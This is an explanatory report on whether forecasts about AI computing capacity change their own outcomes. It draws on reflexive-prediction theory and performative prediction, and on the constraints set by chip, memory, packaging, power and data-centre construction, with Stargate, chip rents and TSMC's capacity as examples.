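# How chip, power and construction limits make some AI forecasts insensitive to their audience

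## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. People who believe it act in ways that push the outcome towards the forecast or away from it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are obvious candidates, because investors, chipmakers, power companies and governments all read them and spend very large sums based on what they expect. But AI depends on chips, buildings and power plants that take months or years to produce. A forecast of how much computing power will exist next spring may therefore have almost no effect on how much there is, however many people believe it.

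### Banks, wheat and comets

The usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank in 1932 that was solvent and well managed. Its depositors heard a rumour that it was insolvent, enough of them believed it and queued to withdraw their savings, and the bank failed within two days. The usual example of a self-defeating forecast comes from farming. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant so much less wheat that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little.

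Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and discussed the self-defeating kind only in a footnote, where he called it "suicidal prophecy". He thought both were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to state exactly when a prediction is reflexive. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026) sets out his four conditions. First, whether the prediction was published affected whether it was true. Second, people would not have held the beliefs they acted on without its publication. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected. The fourth condition fits AI badly because AI forecasts are published routinely.

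Buck's definition also requires a prediction to flip between true and false, which is too strict for most real cases. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, illustrated this with an invented election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Jones wins only if all ten tosses favour him. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had meant to stay at home vote for him, so Smith now wins only if all ten tosses favour Smith. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9% without guaranteeing that he wins. Kopec therefore called a prediction "weakly reflexive" if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event at all, which makes reflexivity a matter of degree.

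Even this definition works poorly for quantities. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, adapted an example from experiments in which people could pay into a common pot. Suppose a theory predicts that people will contribute nothing, but those who hear the prediction give 20% of their money and those who do not hear it give about 50%. The prediction is still false, and its chance of coming exactly true has hardly risen, but it has moved behaviour by about 30 percentage points. Similarly, nobody expects a forecast of next year's computing power to be exactly right, so the important question is how far publishing it moves the result. A forecast's sensitivity is the change in the result at a stated date per unit of change in the published forecast.

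Sensitivity matters for anyone who wants to learn from a forecaster's record. In another of Kopec's examples three voters toss coins to choose between candidates X and Y, and an analyst predicts a win for X from the theory that the first voter will choose X. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is right and 1/4 when it is wrong, so a win for X favours the theory by three to one. If the announcement leads the second voter to choose X outright, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the same win favours the theory by only two to one. Kopec also built versions in which publication strengthens the evidence, or turns it against the theory. A forecast that cannot move its outcome avoids the whole difficulty, and one can take its success or failure at face value. (Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction and still publish a figure that comes true: Grunberg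 (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, notes that in most self-defeating cases at least one such figure exists.)

Writers on the subject usually require that a forecast be public, that people believe it, and that they can act on it. For AI hardware, a fourth condition matters most: the people who act must be able to change the quantity before the date the forecast is about. Suppose the wheat forecast appears a week after sowing. Growers can no longer change their acreage, even if they believe the forecast, but traders can still mark down the price of wheat that afternoon. This fits Harel's argument that a prediction is reflexive only in relation to particular people and their reactions. Reactions to a forecast can't change chip deliveries within about the next quarter, and they can never change the path of Merton's comet.

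### Gigawatts, stocks and flows

The industry measures the size of its data centres by the power they draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). Stargate is a building programme by the AI company OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Its seven American sites should together exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) compares with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts. The most advanced site, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned size of 1.2 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it needs as much electricity as the population of Seattle and has more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

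Some gigawatt figures count the whole facility, including cooling and lighting, while others count only the computing equipment (IT power), which at Abilene comes to 824 megawatts. A gigawatt also supports more computing with newer chips, which do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. For a second Texas site with 1,400 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects the equivalent of 3.6 million, or roughly twice as much computing per megawatt.

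Forecasts also differ in whether they concern a stock or a flow. Installed compute, the total computing power of AI chips in place at a given date, is a stock, while chips sold per quarter are a flow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 16 million H100s by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December. If they had sold a tenth more in the final quarter, the total would have risen by 0.4 million, or 2%. A short burst of extra supply therefore changes a stock only slightly, but when growth is fast, a sustained increase soon changes it substantially. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the compute in place in December had been added that year. Over a year or more, a forecast of installed compute is insensitive to its audience only if something limits the flow.

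Companies use the same chips to train models, by adjusting them on large amounts of data, and to run them in answer to users' requests (inference). The split between the two uses can change quickly even when the total amount of compute cannot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company settles its amount of compute first and demand then decides the split. If more customers arrive than the company expected, less compute is left for research.

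### One forecast, from belief to running models

In the same interview, Amodei put about even odds on AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years, or perhaps three, and he was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten. If people believe him, what has to happen before their belief leads to even one more running chip?

Spending changes first, and plans for it can change quickly from one estimate to the next. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that in October 2026 the analyst firm TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies to more than double their capital spending that year, to $957 billion, and to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027. TrendForce had raised its growth estimate for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

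Orders follow belief less readily, as Amodei's own company shows. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei told Patel that he could not buy compute on that assumption, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and the company would go bankrupt if growth were only fivefold or came a year late. When Patel pressed him on why Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, he first answered that nobody could produce that much. Supply limits and buyers' caution both weaken the link between belief and orders, and the caution comes largely from the delay, since a company that could add capacity in a week would not have to bet on its revenue two years out.

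Chips still have to be installed after they are sold. Epoch AI's working assumption is a lag of one quarter between sale and operation. With a lag of two quarters, only 12 million of those 20 million H100-equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025. Construction takes longer. Epoch AI pieced together the history of the Abilene site from satellite images, filings and company statements, and several of the dates are estimates.

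| Date | Event at Abilene | IT power running |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 MW |
| June 2025 | First racks of chips arrive | 0 MW |
| September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 open | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open | 824 MW |

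The first building took 16 months and the whole site took 29. These figures understate the time needed, because the 200-megawatt substation that could supply the first two buildings dates from 2022. A company then has to train a model on the new machines before it can sell the result.

President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, with a price tag of $500 billion. Builders were already at work in Abilene, as heise online's *AI monster project Stargate is already under construction* reported that week, so nobody who first heard of Stargate from the announcement can have caused the site to exist. Fifteen months later, Abilene was still the only one of the seven sites with any capacity running. Epoch AI first estimated 0.6 gigawatts for the whole facility, then halved the figure in its *Changelog* days later. Belief still had an effect, since the capacity that opened in Abilene in 2026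 reflects what Oracle, OpenAI and their lenders expected in 2024.

### What can move in days, and what cannot

Amodei's caution left Anthropic short of compute. In May 2026 he said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that he gave this as the explanation for the company's "difficulties with compute". A new data centre ordered that spring could not have been ready in time, so Anthropic rented an existing one. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would take over all of Colossus 1, a site with more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, "within the month". The deal sharply increased Anthropic's share of the world's compute without adding to the total. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose by about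 30% that year, according to Epoch AI.

So forecasts about who holds the chips, or what they cost to rent, can be highly reflexive even when a forecast of the total for the same date is not. Share prices react faster still. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that Nvidia's fell 17% in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a strong model that it said had cost little to train. That was news rather than a forecast, but it worked in the same way, by changing what investors expected, while chip factories' output stayed the same that day.

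Announcements and applications belong with the fast group. A developer can publish a plan in an afternoon and file a request for a grid connection soon after, and a bullish forecast gives it a reason to do both. According to SynMax, a firm that sells construction tracking, nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 gigawatts at one time claimed a 2026 opening, but it now expects about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts. SynMax has an interest in making announcements look unreliable, but its lower figure is close to Amodei's own estimate that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts that year. Counting announced projects will therefore make the effect of AI forecasts look large, even though much of the announced capacity will never draw power.

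Next quarter's chip deliveries and the data centre capacity that will be energised (connected and able to run) next year are among the slowest things to respond to a forecast. Most of those chips are already in production. A data centre built at Abilene's pace needs cleared land by August 2026 to open in December 2027. A forecast published in December 2026 would come too late to prompt such a building, though it might still persuade someone to speed up or abandon one already under way.

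Whether a forecast can change its own outcome therefore depends as much on the date as on the quantity. Amodei also expected the industry to add around 100 gigawatts in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. Most of the buildings behind his 2026 figure were already under way when he spoke, but work has not begun on most of the sites for 2029, so his listeners have years to make that figure come true or prove it wrong. The response horizon, the time after which investment prompted by a forecast can noticeably change the outcome, falls somewhere between those two dates. Which AI quantities are insensitive to forecasts about them, and for how long?

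## Why a supply limit blocks the effect of a forecast

Two papers from 1954 proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied forecasts of a commodity's price, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Their proofs showed that the economist Oskar Morgenstern had gone too far in his 1928 thesis, which argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts his argument. How strongly people's reactions change the outcome is a separate question, and for AI hardware the answer depends mainly on whether suppliers can deliver more.

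### Correct forecasts despite reactions

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, condenses Grunberg and Modigliani's model into one equation, which can be written as outcome = R(forecast). R stands for the whole chain of reactions, in which suppliers read the published price forecast, change the price they expect and decide how much to produce, and the market then settles at a price. A public forecast is correct if R returns the same figure that was forecast. Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it comes true once people have reacted to it.

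A forecast that matches the outcome after publication must exist if the outcome stays between a lowest and a highest value and changes with the forecast without jumps. Suppose next year's new data centre capacity must be between 0 and 40 gigawatts. If a forecaster publishes 0, the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and if she publishes 40, it cannot be above. As she raises the forecast from 0 to 40, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Because the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, extends this argument to many quantities at once.

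Such a figure exists, but to find it the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera points out that she may never find it. In 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild extended the model to farm goods and found that if the published forecast was even slightly off, the price never settled at its equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes these demands by distinguishing two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group with many hermits, people keep correcting their expectations after each error, so a forecaster who could have got a figure right in private can also publish a correct one without knowing how many people will believe it. In a group of trackers, whatever everyone believes comes true, and the forecaster's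 main problem is getting people to believe her. Investors in AI behave like trackers when they build because their rivals are building, and like hermits when they hold back because they fear a glut.

### Measuring the reaction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning and gave it a measure. One of their examples is a bank that predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call the way outcomes respond to the published predictor "ε-sensitive" if this inequality holds for every pair of predictors:

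W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂

Here θ and θ′ are the settings of two predictors or, in the simplest case, two figures that a forecaster might publish. D(θ) is the probability distribution of outcomes that follows from publishing θ. W₁ is the "earth mover's distance" between two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W₁ is the least amount of sand times distance needed to turn one heap into the other. The double bars denote the ordinary distance between the two settings. ε is therefore an upper limit on how far outcomes shift per unit of change in the forecast.

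Suppose a forecaster repeatedly publishes a figure, sees what happens, and then publishes the figure that would have fitted best. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is smaller than γ/β, her forecasts converge on a single self-consistent one, wherever she starts. Here γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and β is a limit on how fast the penalty's slope can change. For the most common penalty, the square of the error in one published number, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. The forecast with the smallest achievable error may differ from the self-consistent one, but the distance between them is at most proportional to ε, so when reactions are weak it hardly matters which she looks for.

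Without such a limit, a forecaster may never stop revising. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so a forecaster who keeps updating alternates between publishing 1 and 0.

In the 2025 paper, Perdomo noted that the 1954 proofs showed that correct forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. He supplied an efficient method that works even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, as long as the outcome stays within a bounded range. The forecaster may have to pick her forecast at random. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single figure is correct, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly over 50% is right on average. Her forecast is still nearly useless,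 because its average squared error is 0.25, about as high as it can be in this example. If she had announced 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the error would have been 0.01.

Perdomo's method also improves with repetition, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. That suits a school district that scores thousands of pupils. But someone forecasting how much data centre capacity will open in 2027 gets only one attempt, so a weak audience reaction to the forecast helps her more than the algorithm does.

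Most of this theory also leaves out time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic framework has no memory, and the environment reacts to each predictor as if it were the first. In one of their examples, a navigation app recommends a side road after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest route. Drivers react within minutes, but a council would need years to widen the road. Because reaction times differ this much, a figure for sensitivity needs to include a date.

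### An example in gigawatts

The numbers in this example are invented. People expect the industry to energise 15 gigawatts of new data centre capacity next year. Without any new forecast it would in fact energise 20. A well-known forecaster has worked this out and publishes a figure, and people react in proportion to how much it surprises them:

outcome = y₀ + s(p − p₀)

Here p is the published forecast, p₀ is what people already expected (15), y₀ is the outcome without publication (20), and s is the sensitivity. Only the surprise, p − p₀, changes the outcome, because people have already acted on their expectation of 15. Setting the outcome equal to p gives the self-consistent forecast, (y₀ − s·p₀)/(1 − s).

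| Sensitivity s | Outcome if she publishes 20 GW | Size of the miss | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.25 GW | 0.25 GW | 20.3 GW |
| 0.6 | 23 GW | 3 GW | 27.5 GW |
| −0.6 | 17 GW | 3 GW | 18.1 GW |

If s is 0.05, a forecaster who ignores her own influence will miss by about 1%. Other errors will be much bigger, such as when Epoch AI halved its estimate of Stargate's running capacity within days. The negative value in the last row describes a self-defeating forecast, for example one that leads companies to expect cheap capacity and put off building their own.

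With s at 0.6, the forecaster would have to publish 27.5 gigawatts, almost twice what everyone expects, and she would need a good estimate of s to know that. If she took s to be 0.7, she would publish 31.7 and the outcome would be 30. If she could rerun the year, she could also approach the right figure by trial and error. Publishing 20 gives 23, publishing 23 gives 24.8, and each further round closes 40% of the remaining gap. At s = 1, no forecast can come true, because the outcome is always 5 gigawatts higher than the figure she publishes. In reality, something would eventually stop the outcome from rising, which is why the 1954 proofs needed a highest possible value. For AI hardware, supply sets that value, and it may be close to what the industry is already producing.

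### Why extra demand adds so little capacity

The compute already installed is not enough to explain why s would be 0.05 rather than 0.6 for a forecast of next year's total, because the total is growing too fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a November 2026 figure of 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity in a year. If that pace holds for another year, today's chips will make up 38% of next year's stock, and the other 62% is not yet installed. A forecast that raised the year's installations by a fifth would therefore raise next year's stock by 12%. If the stock were growing by only 5% a year, the same increase in installations would add just 1%. Existing chips limit a forecast's effect more over shorter periods, since at the current pace only about 21% of the stock at the end of a quarter is new.

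Over a year, a small s has to come from the way the inputs combine. A working data centre needs chips, memory, a building and electricity in fairly fixed proportions, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A course page at Stanford describes compute capacity as a chain that grows only as fast as its weakest link. As a formula:

output = the smallest of (demand, chip capacity, building capacity, power capacity)

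Suppose customers want 30 gigawatts of data center capacity next year. Factories can make enough chips for 24, utilities can power 26, and builders can finish 20, so construction limits output to 20. A bullish forecast that raised demand to 36 would leave output at 20, and so would doubling chip production.

A forecast's sensitivity to its audience is the product of two effects: how much demand changes when the forecast changes, and how much output changes when demand does. The first may be very large in AI, where cloud companies have revised spending plans by hundreds of billions of dollars as their expectations changed. But while demand exceeds capacity, the second effect is close to zero, and so is the product. Evidence that AI forecasts sway investors therefore does not yet show that they change how much hardware exists on a given date.

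In practice the second effect is small but not zero. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) points out that higher rents make it worthwhile to keep old chips running for longer, which adds a little to the installed total. But it also reports that in early 2026 memory prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, and that server makers raised prices by more than the added cost. Some operators then slowed or abandoned new deployments because the returns no longer looked good enough. Other buyers may have taken those chips, leaving the total unchanged. Still, a surge of demand can hold some projects back, so the second effect may not always be positive.

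### What the rents of AI chips show

When buyers want more than suppliers can deliver, prices rise and some buyers go without. Both happened in the rental market for AI chips in 2026. Many companies rent chips at an hourly price, usually under contracts of a year or more. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and also arranges some deals itself. Before late 2025, most people in the business had expected the price to drop considerably as Blackwell, Nvidia's next and more efficient generation of chips, arrived. By March 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

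Rents stayed high into the autumn, though the size of the rise depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Comparing an earlier deal price with a later advertised rate would therefore show a 29% rise even if rents had not changed. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on the company's 17 November earnings call that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Nvidia has an incentive to emphasise how well its old chips hold their value, and "up to" describes only the largest increases. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had found some H100 leases renewing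 at the same rate customers had agreed two or three years earlier.

All this time the quantity of new hardware kept to its earlier path. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Rents had been drifting down and then climbed steeply, without a comparable break in that trend. A trend line fitted over several years can hide a modest acceleration, so this does not prove that supply failed to respond at all. It does suggest that most of the adjustment happened in prices. (American auctions for power-plant capacity have followed a similar pattern.)

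SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents mostly to use, especially of coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and to money that AI companies had raised and wanted to spend on chips. Expectations also contributed, since some cloud providers rushed to secure hardware before it became more expensive, which tightened the market further. But the argument that some forecasts are insensitive to their audience does not depend on forecasts having caused the rise. A bullish forecast affects hardware by raising demand, and in 2026 a large rise in demand from any source mostly made chips more expensive.

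Prices reflect only part of the shortage, because suppliers also ration in other ways. Providers of on-demand chips tend to keep their listed prices unchanged for long periods and run out of chips instead. Providers in the contract market could choose their customers and ask for longer terms, and some smaller AI companies agreed to pay more than 20% up front. Large AI developers renewed the leases on their old chips, which kept those chips from reaching anyone else. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes software developers who ran into new usage limits on AI models and took them as signs of a compute shortage.

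The total supply of chips is a poor guide to who gets them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. A company that persuades lenders of a bullish forecast can increase its share, leaving a smaller share for others.

### How much pessimism it takes to reduce output

A supply limit does much more to stop an optimistic forecast from raising output than to stop a pessimistic one from lowering it. If suppliers can deliver 20 gigawatts and buyers want 30, a forecast that cuts demand by a fifth leaves it at 24, so output stays at 20. A forecast that halves demand cuts output to 15. Output falls only if demand drops by more than a third, which is the share that was going unmet. Excess demand, the amount that buyers would take at current prices beyond what suppliers can deliver, is therefore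 the amount by which a forecast can reduce demand without changing output.

Below that point, the outcome can respond sharply to the forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that demand is 30 gigawatts if a trusted forecaster predicts 20, and that each gigawatt she takes off her forecast lowers demand by 3, because lenders and customers lose confidence together. If she predicts 17, demand falls to 21 and the industry still builds 20. If she predicts 15, demand falls to 15. If she predicts 14, demand falls to 12, below her forecast. Forecasts of 20 and 15 would both come true, just as Merton's bank could stay solvent or fail depending on whether its depositors trusted it. Changes in the forecast have no effect above about 16.7 gigawatts, but below that level each gigawatt she cuts lowers the outcome by 3. Anyone who measured the sensitivity during the shortage would have found zero,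 and would have badly underestimated the effect of a much lower forecast.

High rents can also provide part of the protection. If rents rise far enough, excess demand disappears because customers who won't pay the new rent drop out. If demand then weakens, rents fall first, and builders have little reason to cancel a site until they expect rents too low to cover its cost. SemiAnalysis thinks this margin is wide. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could go much higher before users cut back. It bases this partly on its own heavy use of Claude Code, and it expects demand to be this insensitive to price only "for now".

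Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared supply and demand in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. It estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, depending on how much text each request contains. It put demand at current prices between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. These ranges overlap too much to show whether there was a shortage in 2026. But demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, so if both rates continued, demand would nearly triple relative to capacity every year. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows the size of the models that customers are using.

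Those growth rates may not last. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, agrees that capacity has been short since 2022, but he attributes the crunch in the first half of 2026 to sudden success in essentially one use, software development. Demand this concentrated could fall quickly if those customers found a cheaper way to work. He also calls the situation "transitory", with a trillion dollars or more of data centre spending on its way. Even if no customer leaves, new supply narrows the gap between demand and capacity that blocks a forecast's effect. If demand stays at 30 gigawatts while capacity rises to 28, a 7% fall in demand would eliminate the excess, and investment that arrives late can push capacity above demand.

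By late November 2026 there were signs that the shortage was easing in parts of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. But TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports, using figures from the data firm Silicon Data, that renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, at short notice cost 28% more in November than in May. Both reports could be right, since rents could have risen for five months and slipped in the sixth while staying well above their May level. Rents rose less for longer commitments, by 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month ones, as one would expect if renters thought the shortage would ease within a year or two. A gloomy forecast published in December 2026 could probably do more to make itself come true than one published in March, when there was almost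 nothing left to rent.

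## Chip production: wafers, lithography machines, packaging and memory

An AI chip takes about four months to get from the production line to a customer, and a chip factory takes years to build. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. How quickly supply can respond to a forecast therefore depends largely on TSMC, a few memory makers and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs.

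### From blank wafer to finished chip

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across on which a factory builds circuits layer by layer. Manufacturers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation with finer circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips come from the 5-nanometre family, and their successor, Rubin, from the 3-nanometre family. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. About 20 of those rounds need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines for mass production.

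Testing the finished wafer and cutting it into individual processors takes one to four weeks. Each processor needs fast memory beside it. Memory makers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC mounts the processor and several of these stacks on one base. The industry calls this step advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, and the memory has to arrive before they begin.

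Epoch AI estimates that a factory makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Its fuller documentation counts from when the wafer is finished and uses 10 weeks for the processor. On the 16-week estimate, a chip that ships on 31 March 2027 is in production around 9 December 2026, so a forecast published that month can hardly add to first-quarter deliveries.

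### Packaging and memory in 2025

To find out which step was limiting output, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went into AI chips in 2025. It first estimated, mainly from company accounts, how many chips the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had sold or put into stock. From each chip's design, it calculated how many wafers and how much packaging and memory these chips had used, allowing for defective parts. It then divided these amounts by total supply in the weeks when factories would have been making the components. It derived total wafer supply from TSMC's revenue and estimated prices, and based packaging supply on analysts' figures and memory supply on the manufacturers' own estimates of the market. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the calculation repeatedly, each time drawing every input from a plausible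 range.

The four designers used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM (by value), but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI's quarterly version of the work puts these shares at 87%, 90% and 10%. AI companies could therefore still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for CoWoS packaging or HBM.

Epoch AI's conclusion that packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025 seems right. Two of the three big HBM makers, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold out for the year, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had repeatedly said CoWoS was sold out. AI companies' high share of purchases doesn't prove a shortage on its own, since they might buy nearly all of a component that few others want and still have plenty.

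During 2025, memory replaced packaging as the tighter constraint. The four designers took 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter but only 84% in the fourth, because TSMC had expanded it. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about two-thirds over 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips carry far more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300, a late Blackwell model, has 288, so HBM output could double without any increase in the number of chips.

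The packaging limit loosened fast. Epoch AI collected these estimates from analysts, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Growth over the year, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, so a forecaster who treated it as a fixed limit at the end of 2023 would have been badly wrong about 2025. Patel points out that packaging is much simpler than making processors. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

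### The shift to wafers in 2026

More packaging capacity raises chip output only until another input runs short. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) reported that processor wafers and memory had become the main limits, and that wafer supply was tightest for TSMC's 3-nanometre generation.

Until then, phones and PCs had used most 3-nanometre wafers, while most AI chips came from the 5-nanometre family. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to 3 nanometres at about the same time, and AMD had already begun. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and their model gave 86% for 2027. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they cover one generation of technology and also count the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Still,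 they suggest that AI companies will soon have few 3-nanometre wafers left to take from other buyers.

The wafer shortage probably also explains why packaging is growing more slowly. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of processors it can make, since it would gain nothing from being able to package more. They described packaging in March as tight but easing. TSMC still considered it in short supply in July, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the company's call with analysts.

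### Why a factory cannot quickly make more

Factories make chips in cleanrooms, large halls with almost no dust in the air. Chiam and colleagues name cleanroom space as the reason TSMC couldn't simply add 3-nanometre production. TSMC first has to build the hall, then install and adjust the machines, and then raise output gradually while learning to make fewer defective chips. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that building a factory takes two to three years and bringing it up to full output takes another one to two. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that a new generation of technology takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume output.

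TSMC can raise its spending much sooner than its output. In April the company expected to invest close to $56 billion in 2026, and in July it raised the figure to $60–64 billion. It had invested $101 billion over the previous three years. But Chiam and colleagues note that although the AI boom began in late 2022, TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. Part of the 2026 shortage therefore comes from TSMC's cautious spending in those years, as the company checks its customers' forecasts against its own.

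Output of 3-nanometre wafers rose a lot in 2026. The 3-nanometre generation made up 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to a Chinese transcript of its October call (张, *台积电法说会*). It had been 25% in the first quarter, when TSMC's total revenue was also lower. If wafers made up a constant share of total revenue, revenue from 3-nanometre wafers rose by about 70% in half a year. Higher prices or a different mix of products may account for some of that. None of the new 3-nanometre factories that TSMC had announced in April was in production yet, so the growth must have come mostly from existing sites. Revenue from the 5-nanometre generation stayed almost flat, which fits TSMC's statement that it was converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work.

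A supply limit can grow quickly and still make a forecast insensitive to its audience. Whether it does depends on how much of the growth was a response to new demand and how much TSMC had already arranged. The revenue figures don't show the split.

### Announcements and the work behind them

TSMC had usually stopped adding capacity to a generation of technology once it reached its target. In April 2026 it made an exception and announced three more factories for 3-nanometre chips, and in October it added a fourth.

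| Factory | Announced for extra 3-nm capacity | Volume production due | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | April 2026 | First half of 2027 | 9–14 |
| Arizona, second factory | April 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 15–17 |
| Japan, second factory | April 2026 | 2028 | 21–32 |
| Tainan, further factory | October 2026 | First half of 2028 | 15–20 |

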